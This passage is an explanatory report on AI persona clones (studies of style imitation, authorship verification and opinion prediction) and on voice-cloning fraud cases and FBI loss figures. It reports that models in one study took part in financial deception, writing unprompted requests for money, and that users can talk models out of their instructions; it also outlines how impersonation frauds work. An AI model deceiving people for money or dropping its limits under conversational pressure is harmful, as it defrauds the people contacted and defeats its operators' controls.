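In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in clones of 12 people. When they gave a fine-tuned model a memory of past events, judges' ratings of how human it seemed on personal topics rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On general topics its ratings fell slightly, apparently because the model forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

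| | Style | Facts | Opinions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing samples in the prompt | Surface habits, often exaggerated | Only those in the samples | Only those in the samples | Little evidence |
| Retrieval from messages | Weak | Good if the search finds the right passage | Good | Little evidence |
| Fine-tuning on the person's writing | Good | Patchy | Weaker than retrieval | Little evidence |
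| Interview or survey answers in the prompt | Rarely tested | Good | Good on familiar topics | Poor |

A clone can be fairly elaborate without any fine-tuning. Wellyanto and colleagues built a clone of their lead author using a prompt that contained his personality test results, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and 50 passages retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages. Each call to the model cost about four cents.

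### How researchers measure likeness

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Forensic linguists were doing this long before chatbots. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell his writing from hers because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

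Software can use embeddings to compare an imitation with the target's real writing, much as it does for voices. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between Amazon reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so an imitation passed if its distance from the target's real reviews was below that.

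Other researchers ask strangers to judge a text blind, or ask friends whether it sounds like the person they know. Researchers can also set the writing aside and compare the clone's answers to a questionnaire with the person's. People don't always give the same answers twice, so some studies divide the clone's accuracy by the person's own consistency when they answer again two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes this adjustment. A score of 1.0 means that the clone predicts the person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

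These measures can disagree because they rely on different evidence. Verification software detects patterns that readers don't notice, and it may reject a text just because it looks machine-made. Strangers can only compare a text with what they would expect from such a person. When Guo and colleagues had people rank a volunteer's real replies alongside cloned ones, seven acquaintances most often ranked the real replies first. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred one of the clones to the real replies.

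A clone could answer survey questions as a person would without sounding like them, because questionnaires measure almost nothing about style. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans using transcripts of two-hour interviews. When they reduced the transcripts to bullet points, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy on survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

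### Imitating ordinary writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 400 everyday authors. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and was asked to write that text in the person's style. Verification software then compared the result with the original. It judged 95% of GPT-4o's news articles and 96% of its emails to be by the same author as the original, but only 64% of its forum posts and 19% of its blog posts.

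The high scores are weak evidence of imitation. GPT-4o scored 93% on news and 85% on email without any writing samples, when it had no style to copy. The summary gave it the topic, and the verification software probably counted the shared topic as a sign of shared authorship. Adding samples raised the scores by only 2 percentage points for news and 11 each for email and blogs. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

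Zeng and Nini also used GPT-4o and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, but got the opposite result. They had the model rewrite one person's text in the style of many others, so a shared topic could no longer help the imitations pass. Six established authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, whether they were emails, text messages or tweets. Elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request.

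Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, probably because people repeat their favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more. These methods may therefore have been detecting machine-written text as much as a difference in author. A reader who doesn't notice the extra variety could still be fooled.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Gupta and Ishihara had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, imitate 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Five of the models passed the threshold at most 3% of the time. On average, those five models' reviews were further from the target's style than a review by a random other person, though Claude's were only slightly further.

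Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Each set of 200 reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples, even when the prompt forbade copying. The pass rate is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anyone's style. Copying might still help a fraudster, since a recipient who sees a friend's actual sentences has a good reason to believe the message.

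All of these results concern prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025), in which more strategic attacks fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time.

### Famous authors and public figures

Fine-tuning made a large difference in the best experiment on literary style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had chatbots and trained writers imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared a chatbot's passage with a writer's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing chose the prompted chatbots' text about 29% of the time. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors, these readers chose its text 74% of the time.

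In the second result, readers chose the machine 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread as "eight times as often". The odds ratio is larger because it divides the odds for the machine (2.9 to 1) by the odds for the human (1 to 2.9), which amounts to squaring 2.9.

Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. A leading AI detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so defences that work against prompted imitations may fail against a fine-tuned clone. The median cost per author was $81. However, the human passages were also imitations, so the experiment shows that fine-tuned models can beat trained imitators, but not that readers would mistake their work for the author's own.

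In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the original panellists. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic than transcripts of the real ones. The difference was medium-sized when people saw one answer at a time (d = 0.66) and small when they saw both side by side (d = 0.22).

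Participants were partly comparing speech with writing. The panellists had answered live on television, and their transcripts were full of phrases such as "I think", while ChatGPT's answers were polished prose that kept close to the question. The result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT sounded more like the panellists than they did themselves. Participants did pay some attention to the supposed speaker, because they rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong person.

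### Judges who know the person

Only a few small experiments have tested persona clones on people who know the person being imitated. Shi and colleagues had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a clone of that person, then judge whether their partner was human. The best clone, a small fine-tuned model with a memory of past events, was judged human 44.4% of the time. The best prompted model, a version of Claude, passed 25% of the time. Real people passed only 70.5% of the time, so participants who were looking for machines also often mistook people they knew for clones.

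Judges who rarely texted the person were worse at spotting clones, even if they were close friends or siblings. Questions about where the person was or about something in the news reliably exposed the clones. A clone with access to a search engine could now answer questions about the news, but it would still have to guess where the person was.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested an AI clone of the lead author on 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for between two and thirteen years, without telling them that a machine was involved. Each judge chatted with him and the clone, then chose which was the real one. They chose the clone in 7 of the 20 rounds. In another test, judges chose between the clone and a mutual friend who was pretending to be him, and picked the clone in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Asked afterward whether any player might have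 been an AI, 14 of the 20 judges said they had not suspected it.

The clone was recognizable mostly because it exaggerated the author's habits. Judges noticed too many emojis and a greeting that appeared three times in the same format. The clone also avoided arguments that the author would have joined. However, he had to keep up two conversations at once, which may have made him seem less like himself and made the clone harder to identify.

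The results of the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Shi and colleagues had people judge one partner at a time, while Wellyanto and colleagues made them choose between two. The results can be roughly compared using d′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for synthetic speech. Shi and colleagues' pass rates of 70.5% for real people and 44.4% for clones give d′ = 0.54 − (−0.14) = 0.68. The standard formula for a choice between two options divides d′ by √2, giving 0.48, which corresponds to 68% correct answers on a normal curve. Judges would then pick the clone about 32% of the time, close to the 35% that Wellyanto and colleagues observed, though with only 20 rounds, such close agreement is partly luck.

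These studies provide very little evidence about the recipients who matter most, such as a spouse or an elderly parent. Most of the judges in *IMPersona* were computer science students in their early twenties, the judges of the lead author's clone were all men aged 24 to 41, and Guo and colleagues excluded close relatives. All of the judges also knew they were being tested on who had written something, and none received a clone's message without warning. The studies did not measure whether the judges trusted the clone or would have done what it asked.

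The clones also ran on models that are now old. Even the study from November 2026 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. Current models may be much more convincing, especially with fine-tuning, but none of these studies tested that.

### Predicting what a person would say or do

The largest studies of individual clones compare answers rather than writing. Park and colleagues first released their simulations in 2024 and have since rerun them with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model. They tested them on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, with these results:

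| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation scores 0.92 relative to people's own consistency (72.8% divided by 79.5%). Giving everyone the most common answer would already score 0.75, so the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

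Decisions were much harder to predict. Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed their choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, so two hours of someone's life story did not make the predictions more accurate. The simulations also stayed closer than real people to the choices that would earn the most money. This is a serious weakness in a clone that negotiates or spends money on someone's behalf.

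Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results on opinions as well in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built clones from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested the clones on 164 new outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The average correlation between the clones' answers and those of their human counterparts was only 0.20. The clones were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for clones given only demographic details and 62.9% for random answers.

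The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations further from anything the clones had been told. The newer model may also have helped.

A low average error can be misleading because most people are fairly close to the average on most personality traits, so a model that predicts an average person every time will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models do roughly this when they try to predict someone's personality from their writing. Such a clone would miss the person's unusual traits, which are often the ones friends know best.

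### The case for persona clones

Many uses don't require deceiving anyone. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that a clone could draft emails, attend routine meetings, or preserve someone's way of talking for their grandchildren. Wang and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to replace people's own voices with a generic style. People who already write with a chatbot would regain some of their own voice if it imitated their style well.

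Social scientists hope to test surveys and policies on simulated people before turning to real ones. Today they often describe a person to a model by age, sex, race and politics, which invites stereotypes. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations built this way agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61%. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. These results can be read as evidence that a detailed clone treats people more fairly than a crude one.

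The case for a system that writes as a particular person is strongest when that person can check the output. A user who reads a drafted email before sending it will catch an opinion they don't hold. Wellyanto and colleagues propose that clones act alone only in low-stakes tasks and require approval for payments or legal commitments. They add that a prompt can't enforce these limits, because users can override a model's instructions through conversation. In their view, separate software has to block the forbidden actions.

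### False statements, deceived contacts and consent

A clone can misrepresent someone even if nobody intends it to. In the experiment by Herbold and colleagues, participants judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from what the panellist had said. These differences had only a weak correlation (−0.16) with how authentic participants found the answers. People can therefore accept a false account of someone's views because it sounds plausible. Over 85% of the participants wanted any use of AI in public debate to be disclosed.

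An impersonator can approach a person's private contacts more easily than the public, and those contacts may act on what they read. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually took part in financial deception, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. Many refused a direct request, but when the prompt included a payment account, the models wrote requests for money without being told to.

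Consent is difficult because a message archive belongs to more than one person. Wellyanto and colleagues cloned their lead author using an archive that contained conversations with 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to its use. The researchers removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations and later destroyed the data. Shi and colleagues were stricter and left out messages from anyone who had not consented. Asking for consent is possible in a study of 12 volunteers, but a company could hardly ask everyone who has ever texted a user of its product.

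In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that critics objected mainly to the lack of notice or an opt-out for the other people in those conversations. They suggest building consent controls into the messaging platforms, which could notify both sides and respect a refusal. But the plugin reads a copy of the messages stored on the user's computer, which the platform can't control.

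People have few ways to stop others from making a clone of them. A motivated amateur could build one from a message archive, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) notes that copyright law does not protect style as such. Wellyanto and colleagues propose letting people demand the removal of an unauthorised clone through a takedown procedure like the one for pirated films. Takedowns would help against a public chatbot but not against a clone that someone runs privately to write messages.

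The dead can't file such a demand or correct what a replica says for them. Someone could agree to a replica while alive, but that consent wouldn't settle what it may say about events after their death. Its answers about those events would be predictions, which relatives couldn't check with the person. None of the experiments above tested how bereaved people respond to a replica, or whether they take its words as the dead person's own.

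## Fraud and impersonation: steps, cases and losses

Fraudsters posed as relatives, bosses and police officers long before anyone could clone a voice. In a grandparent scam, for example, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who needs money at once. Cloning improves the impostor's voice but leaves the rest of the fraud much as before. How much danger it adds depends on how often victims pay or hang up because of the voice. Real cases give some idea of this, but in most of them nobody can prove that the voice was a clone.

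### A kidnapping by telephone

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had taken her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave the house.

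Del Mastro followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He then told her that her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. The police are investigating, but Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back.

The daughter's voice took up very little of those five hours. The man did the rest of the talking, in a voice Del Mastro had never heard. Nautilus describes the daughter's part as a short recording, and Del Mastro remembers a few frightened phrases before it cut off. The cloned voice never had to answer a question, and most of the faults that give clones away, such as bad timing in conversation or a flattened accent, would be hard to notice in a few seconds of sobbing.

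### From choosing a victim to taking the money

An imitation fraud starts with a relationship that makes the request seem natural. Parents pay to save their children, and employees follow their managers' instructions. Fraudsters exploited these relationships without cloning, and many frauds don't involve a familiar voice at all. Cronache della Campania's *24 suspects in booby trapped wire transfers and funds to the Camorra* (2026) describes an Italian investigation into a group that allegedly texted customers in a bank's name about a suspicious transfer, then called them as the bank's anti-fraud office and talked them into moving the money. Customers don't know what that office sounds like, so the caller only has to sound confident. Cloning matters more when the victim would recognise the real person's voice.

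The next step, obtaining a sample of the voice, is the only one that older scams lacked. Impostors have always needed some facts, such as the name of a grandchild or a company's finance director. Cloning a voice also requires a recording, and a few seconds can be enough. Arshad reports that scammers take samples from videos people post on Instagram and TikTok. Recordings of executives and politicians are even easier to get, because they speak in public as part of their jobs. But a recording doesn't show where the person is today or what they would normally ask for, and a mistake about either can expose the fraud.

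Fraudsters may contact victims by message or live call. Before voice cloning, a gang that wanted to imitate a particular woman needed a woman who could act and sounded roughly like her. With cloning, one person can play a daughter and an elderly lawyer on the same day. AI text systems help with written messages in a similar way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, notes that investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

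Urgency and secrecy keep victims from checking the story, and fraudsters relied on both before voice cloning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Southern California Men Arrested Indictment Alleging Scheme Targeting Elderly* describes callers who allegedly told people to move their savings quickly out of "corrupted" accounts. Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026) describes a typical family version, in which a supposed grandchild claims to have had a car accident and asks the grandparent to keep it secret. Del Mastro's caller used both tactics, demanding haste and asking whether she was alone.

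A frightened, familiar voice may make the urgency more believable. Hyun, the marketing researcher, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice resembles that of someone they know. This is plausible, but her experiments tested voices that resembled the listener's own, so they are weak evidence about how people respond to a clone of their daughter's voice. Controlled trials of imitated callers are better evidence.

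Voice cloning changes almost nothing about the payment, because the fraudster still has to move the money somewhere the victim can't recover it. *Three Defendants Indicted for Alleged Multi-State Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Michigan, 2026) describes charges against three people accused of taking part in a scheme whose callers posed as federal agents and persuaded victims to convert their retirement savings into gold. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collects gold or cash. This type of fraud needs only a convincing story and someone to pick up the parcel, yet losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. That total equals roughly a third of the losses in all complaints that mention AI.

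### A law officer's voicemail

In October 2026, police in Florida reported that scammers had cloned an Osceola County officer's voice and left a voicemail for a resident. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that the scammers also used the officer's picture. Callers in this type of scam usually threaten people with arrest over a warrant or missed jury duty.

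It isn't entirely clear whose voice they copied. Cole names Sheriff Steve Moser, but also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon about the case and links to a local news story about a sheriff's captain, so Moser is probably the captain. Cole doesn't report that anyone lost money.

Few residents would know a captain's voice well enough to notice if a stranger called instead. A clone would help fool those who knew him or looked up a video to check. For everyone else, his name, his picture and the threat of arrest probably mattered more than his voice. Cole mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania within the same week. Some of those callers reportedly had voices and tones like those of local officers, but an official manner is not hard to imitate, and the reports don't explicitly mention cloning.

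The FBI's figures also suggest that people who pose as officials rarely need AI. In 2025 the bureau received 32,424 complaints about government impersonation, with losses of $798 million. Only 260 of the complaints mentioned AI.

### Ministers and senior officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials or their contacts. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the impersonation back to 2023 and included officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets. The earlier date doesn't establish that the impostors were already using cloned voices in 2023.

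Impostors posing as senior U.S. officials work more slowly than those who fake a kidnapping. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* describes a first message that often refers to the recipient's own work, such as trade or security policy. After a short exchange, the impostor urges the recipient to move to an encrypted messaging service. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) reports that the impostor may then discuss current events, offer a meeting with someone important, or ask for copies of personal documents. Some ask for a wire transfer. CyberScoop reports that the impostors also seek sensitive or classified information, so financial losses alone would understate the harm.

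A cloned voice probably helps the impersonator more here than it did in Florida, because an official's relatives and colleagues know the official's voice and would notice if a stranger read out the same message. The clone only has to be convincing for one short message, after which the conversation can continue in writing.

In early 2025, Italian fraudsters who sounded like Defence Minister Guido Crosetto called wealthy business people and asked them to help pay for the release of kidnapped journalists. Iran had just freed the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala, which made the false story believable. StratNews Global names the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Prada's co-founder Patrizio Bertelli among the targets. Only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is believed to have paid. Investigators found nearly €1 million of his money in a Dutch account and blocked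 it, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025).

Most reported frauds come to light because someone paid, which makes cloned voices seem to work almost every time. The Crosetto case is useful because it includes some failed attempts. At least two well-known people received the same approach and apparently sent nothing. The success rate is still unknown because nobody has published how many people the callers tried or how many of them heard the voice.

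### Executives, lawyers and €95 million

In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina. Messina runs Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from a senior partner at a prominent law firm, who confirmed the request. He told his finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong, totalling €95 million (about $108 million).

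Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) bases this account on two unnamed sources, who say the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered about €53 million. The sources put the missing money at €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

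The fraudsters reportedly cloned the lawyer's voice and used it only to confirm a request that Molesini had already received in writing. To Molesini, this would have looked like confirmation from a second, independent person, although the fraudsters were behind both contacts. Reuters doesn't report whether he knew the lawyer's voice. If he didn't, a well-spoken accomplice might have deceived him just as well without a voice clone.

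In November 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three foreign nationals of using AI to pose as corporate executives and lawyers, as Li (2026) reports in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*. The scheme allegedly took in over $129 million. The men are in Europe awaiting extradition and face charges that include conspiracy and money laundering, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. A trial could establish how the voices were made, which news reports of a fraud can rarely do.

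In 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup suspected that a message was an attempt to deceive him. He then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognised. This false corroboration persuaded him to pay out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Arshad uses the case to show that experienced professionals are vulnerable too. Since the fakes had faces as well as voices, the case is weak evidence of what the voices would have achieved alone.

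Knowing the person being impersonated can also protect an employee. In July 2024, a caller posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked an executive at the company to prepare a large sum for a deal in China. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) reports that the call raised suspicions.

### What the FBI counted

In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of the total and accounted for 4.3% of all losses. The bureau did not use the label in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

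The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the fraudster used AI. The label could cover a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, or one that wrongly blamed a deepfake. It would not cover a complaint from someone who was fooled by a voice clone but never suspected one.

Each complaint has at most one crime type. The table shows the type with the largest AI-related losses and the three types that would include most impersonations of bosses, relatives and officials. "Business email compromise" covers fraudulent payment requests to companies, including requests by phone. "Confidence and romance" includes grandparent scams.

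| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
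| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20,877 million | $893 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some of these frauds use cloned voices of celebrities or chief executives in fake endorsements, but many rely on written conversations, fake profiles or video. The total is therefore a poor measure of losses from voice cloning, although articles about scams that clone a relative's voice often quote it.

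The FBI doesn't publish a count of complaints about cloned voices. The nearest figure is just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. This figure appears in the AI chapter of the FBI's report, but it's unclear whether every case involved AI. The three impersonation categories together include 1,021 complaints that mention AI, with losses of about $56 million. Many of these complaints probably concern chatbots or fake pictures, and some voice cases will be in other categories, so $56 million is only a rough indication of losses from voice cloning.

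The published breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints in the FBI's list of crime types total 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. That leaves nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses without a published type. If these included many voice cases, the total for impersonation would be considerably higher.

Older people bear a large share of the losses. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 each. Everyone else, including people who gave no age, lost about $28,000 each. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that found no difference by age in how often people fall for scams. Older people may lose more because they have more savings, and people who lose a great deal may be more likely to file a complaint.

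### Was the voice a clone?

Victims seldom have a recording of the call. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* described a call to a man from someone who sounded like his wife. The caller asked for a credit card number, saying she had forgotten her wallet and needed petrol. His wife was at home with him and drove an electric car. He noticed an odd rhythm in the voice but thought it sounded exactly like her, and he later wished he had recorded it. Nobody can now check whether he heard a clone, a person using voice-changing software, or a stranger with a similar voice.

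The man doubted that the caller was an AI because the replies came quickly. Quick replies used to be a reasonable sign of a human caller, but systems such as PersonaPlex now reply almost instantly. His case also shows that the caller's story matters. He writes that he would have believed the call if his wife had been out and the request had been about something other than petrol.

An ordinary actor can be mistaken for a relative. The call is short, the line is poor, and a crying person doesn't sound like themselves. The caller has also said who is crying, so the parent isn't trying to identify an unknown voice. Tang and Groh found that even calm listeners make such errors with strangers' voices. Kanber and colleagues found that people recognise friends and partners far more reliably, but they tested ordinary speech with only three possible speakers, which is much easier than identifying someone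 from a few seconds of sobbing.

Del Mastro is certain that she heard her daughter's voice. Her certainty would be stronger evidence of cloning if we also heard from all the parents who received such calls and weren't convinced. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 kidnapping calls with an actor, who convinces 2% of the parents, and 100 with a clone, which convinces 15%. The actor will then convince 20 parents and the clone 15, so most of the convinced parents will have heard an actor, even though the clone is over seven times as convincing.

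These numbers are invented. If there were equal numbers of each kind of call, about 88% of the convinced parents would have heard a clone. The likelihood that a convinced victim heard a clone therefore depends on how common cloning already is among fraudsters, which is what the reports are supposed to show. As clones get cheaper, it becomes more reasonable to assume that a convincing voice was cloned.

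Some cases leave better evidence because the voice was recorded. The Florida scammers left a voicemail, and the people posing as US officials sent voice messages. Investigators can compare such recordings with the real person's speech to judge whether the voice was cloned, although software and human listeners both make mistakes. Finding the cloned audio on a suspect's computer could settle the question. In the Fideuram case, the public evidence is the word of two unnamed sources, who may have seen an investigation's findings or may only be repeating what the victims believed.

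### The case that the danger is overstated

Complaints that mention AI account for 1.2% of losses from impersonation of companies, relatives and officials, or $56 million of about $4.8 billion. Most impostors evidently use only email, a script and an unfamiliar voice, or at least their victims notice nothing else.

These figures also provide little evidence that AI makes each fraud more profitable. The average loss is about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI and $20,700 in all complaints, but almost all of this gap comes from investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. The comparison is crude because the mix of other crimes also differs, and because cloning could raise the number of victims without raising the loss per victim.

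Commentators sometimes overstate the danger by combining figures. In the FBI's report, people aged 60 and over lost $7.748 billion to all kinds of crime, including about $1.04 billion to tech-support scams. The separate figure for distress scams among people of all ages is just over $5 million. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) attributes the full $7.748 billion to distress and tech-support scams against older Americans.

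A fraud can also use a cloned voice without the clone causing the loss. Some people who paid after hearing a cloned voice would have paid an ordinary impostor. Del Mastro spent five hours following the orders of a man she didn't know, so fear and isolation were clearly much of the reason she complied. But she might have hung up in the first minute if she hadn't heard a few seconds of what seemed to be her daughter's voice. Her case can't show whether she would have, and more cases like it can't show how often the clone causes the loss.

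### The case that it is undercounted

Many victims don't realize they have dealt with an AI, and some are unaware of the fraud itself. SecureWorld reports that the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and found that 78% were unaware of the fraud. These victims can't report the crime or describe the software used in it. Victims are also less likely to mention AI when the clone is more convincing.

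The FBI makes a similar argument from its investment figures. It treats the gap between $632 million in AI-related losses and over $8 billion in total losses as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the gap would be the same if fraudsters had used no AI in the other cases. SecureWorld goes further and calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". But the label requires only a reference to AI, so some of the counted losses may have had nothing to do with it, and the true figure could be lower.

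Surveys give better evidence of underreporting. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimate that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. The FBI received about a million complaints of all kinds, with losses of $21 billion. According to the survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim was scammed once, that would be around 1.8 million scams, some 80 times the number of complaints to the FBI that mention AI.

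The survey doesn't solve the attribution problem, because its respondents may also have been wrong about what they had encountered. Its 12% figure covers every use of AI, including fake pictures and chatbots. Even so, the survey makes it hard to believe that 22,364 is close to the true number of AI frauds.

Companies have their own reasons not to disclose fraud losses. Fideuram lost €95 million in February 2026, but the public did not learn of it until September. When Molesini resigned in March, he cited personal reasons, and the bank gave no further explanation. A smaller loss at a less prominent company might never become public.

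A single case can exceed the official totals. The FBI's figure for AI-related business email compromise for all of 2025 is $30 million. The alleged proceeds in the Manhattan indictment are more than four times as large, and the Fideuram transfers more than three times. The comparison is loose, because the FBI's figure includes only complaints from 2025, and Fideuram is an Italian bank that lost its money in 2026. But it shows that the $30 million total deserves little weight, since one more large complaint could multiply it.

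Both arguments can be partly right. If the FBI's figures left out nine-tenths of the AI-related losses in its three impersonation categories, AI's true share of losses in those categories would be about 12% instead of 1.2%, or some $560 million a year. That would be a serious crime problem, but nearly nine-tenths of the recorded impersonation losses would still come from fraud without AI. Cloned voices alone would account for a smaller share, unless victims overlook them much more often than they overlook other kinds of AI.

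## Experiments on compliance with imitated callers and senders

Researchers can stage a fraud, change one feature of the caller or message, and count how many people obey. This offers some evidence of whether Deborah Del Mastro would have responded differently if she had heard a stranger's sobs in place of her daughter's. Most of these experiments change the story, the personal details or the software, and very few change whose voice or writing the target seems to be dealing with.

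### Why people obey callers they suspect

Much of the research on cloned voices asks people how trustworthy a voice sounds. That leaves out what they stand to lose. Let p be a listener's estimate of the chance that a call is genuine, L the loss from ignoring a genuine call, and C the loss from obeying a fake one. Obeying is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

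p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a caller who claims to be from the bank asks for a security code. If ignoring a genuine call costs $50 in inconvenience and obeying a fake one costs $2,000, the listener should be about 98% sure the call is genuine before reading out the code. Now suppose the caller demands $5,000 for a kidnapped daughter, and the parent would give $1 million to keep her safe. The threshold falls to 0.5%, so a parent who thinks the call is almost certainly fake could still reasonably pay.

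Frightened people don't do this calculation on the telephone, but it explains how two listeners can give a voice the same low rating and then act in opposite ways. It also suggests that a cloned voice in a distress call doesn't have to be very convincing, as long as the parent can't quite rule out that it's real.

Average ratings can also miss an effect that matters to fraudsters. A slightly better voice may not change how most listeners respond, but it may persuade the few who were already close to complying.

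### Calls to 3,000 office phones

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment at Arizona State University. In March 2017, the team rang 3,000 work phones without warning the staff. A recorded message claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or from a fictitious university pay office. It told listeners to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only whether they pressed any keys, then revealed the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them.

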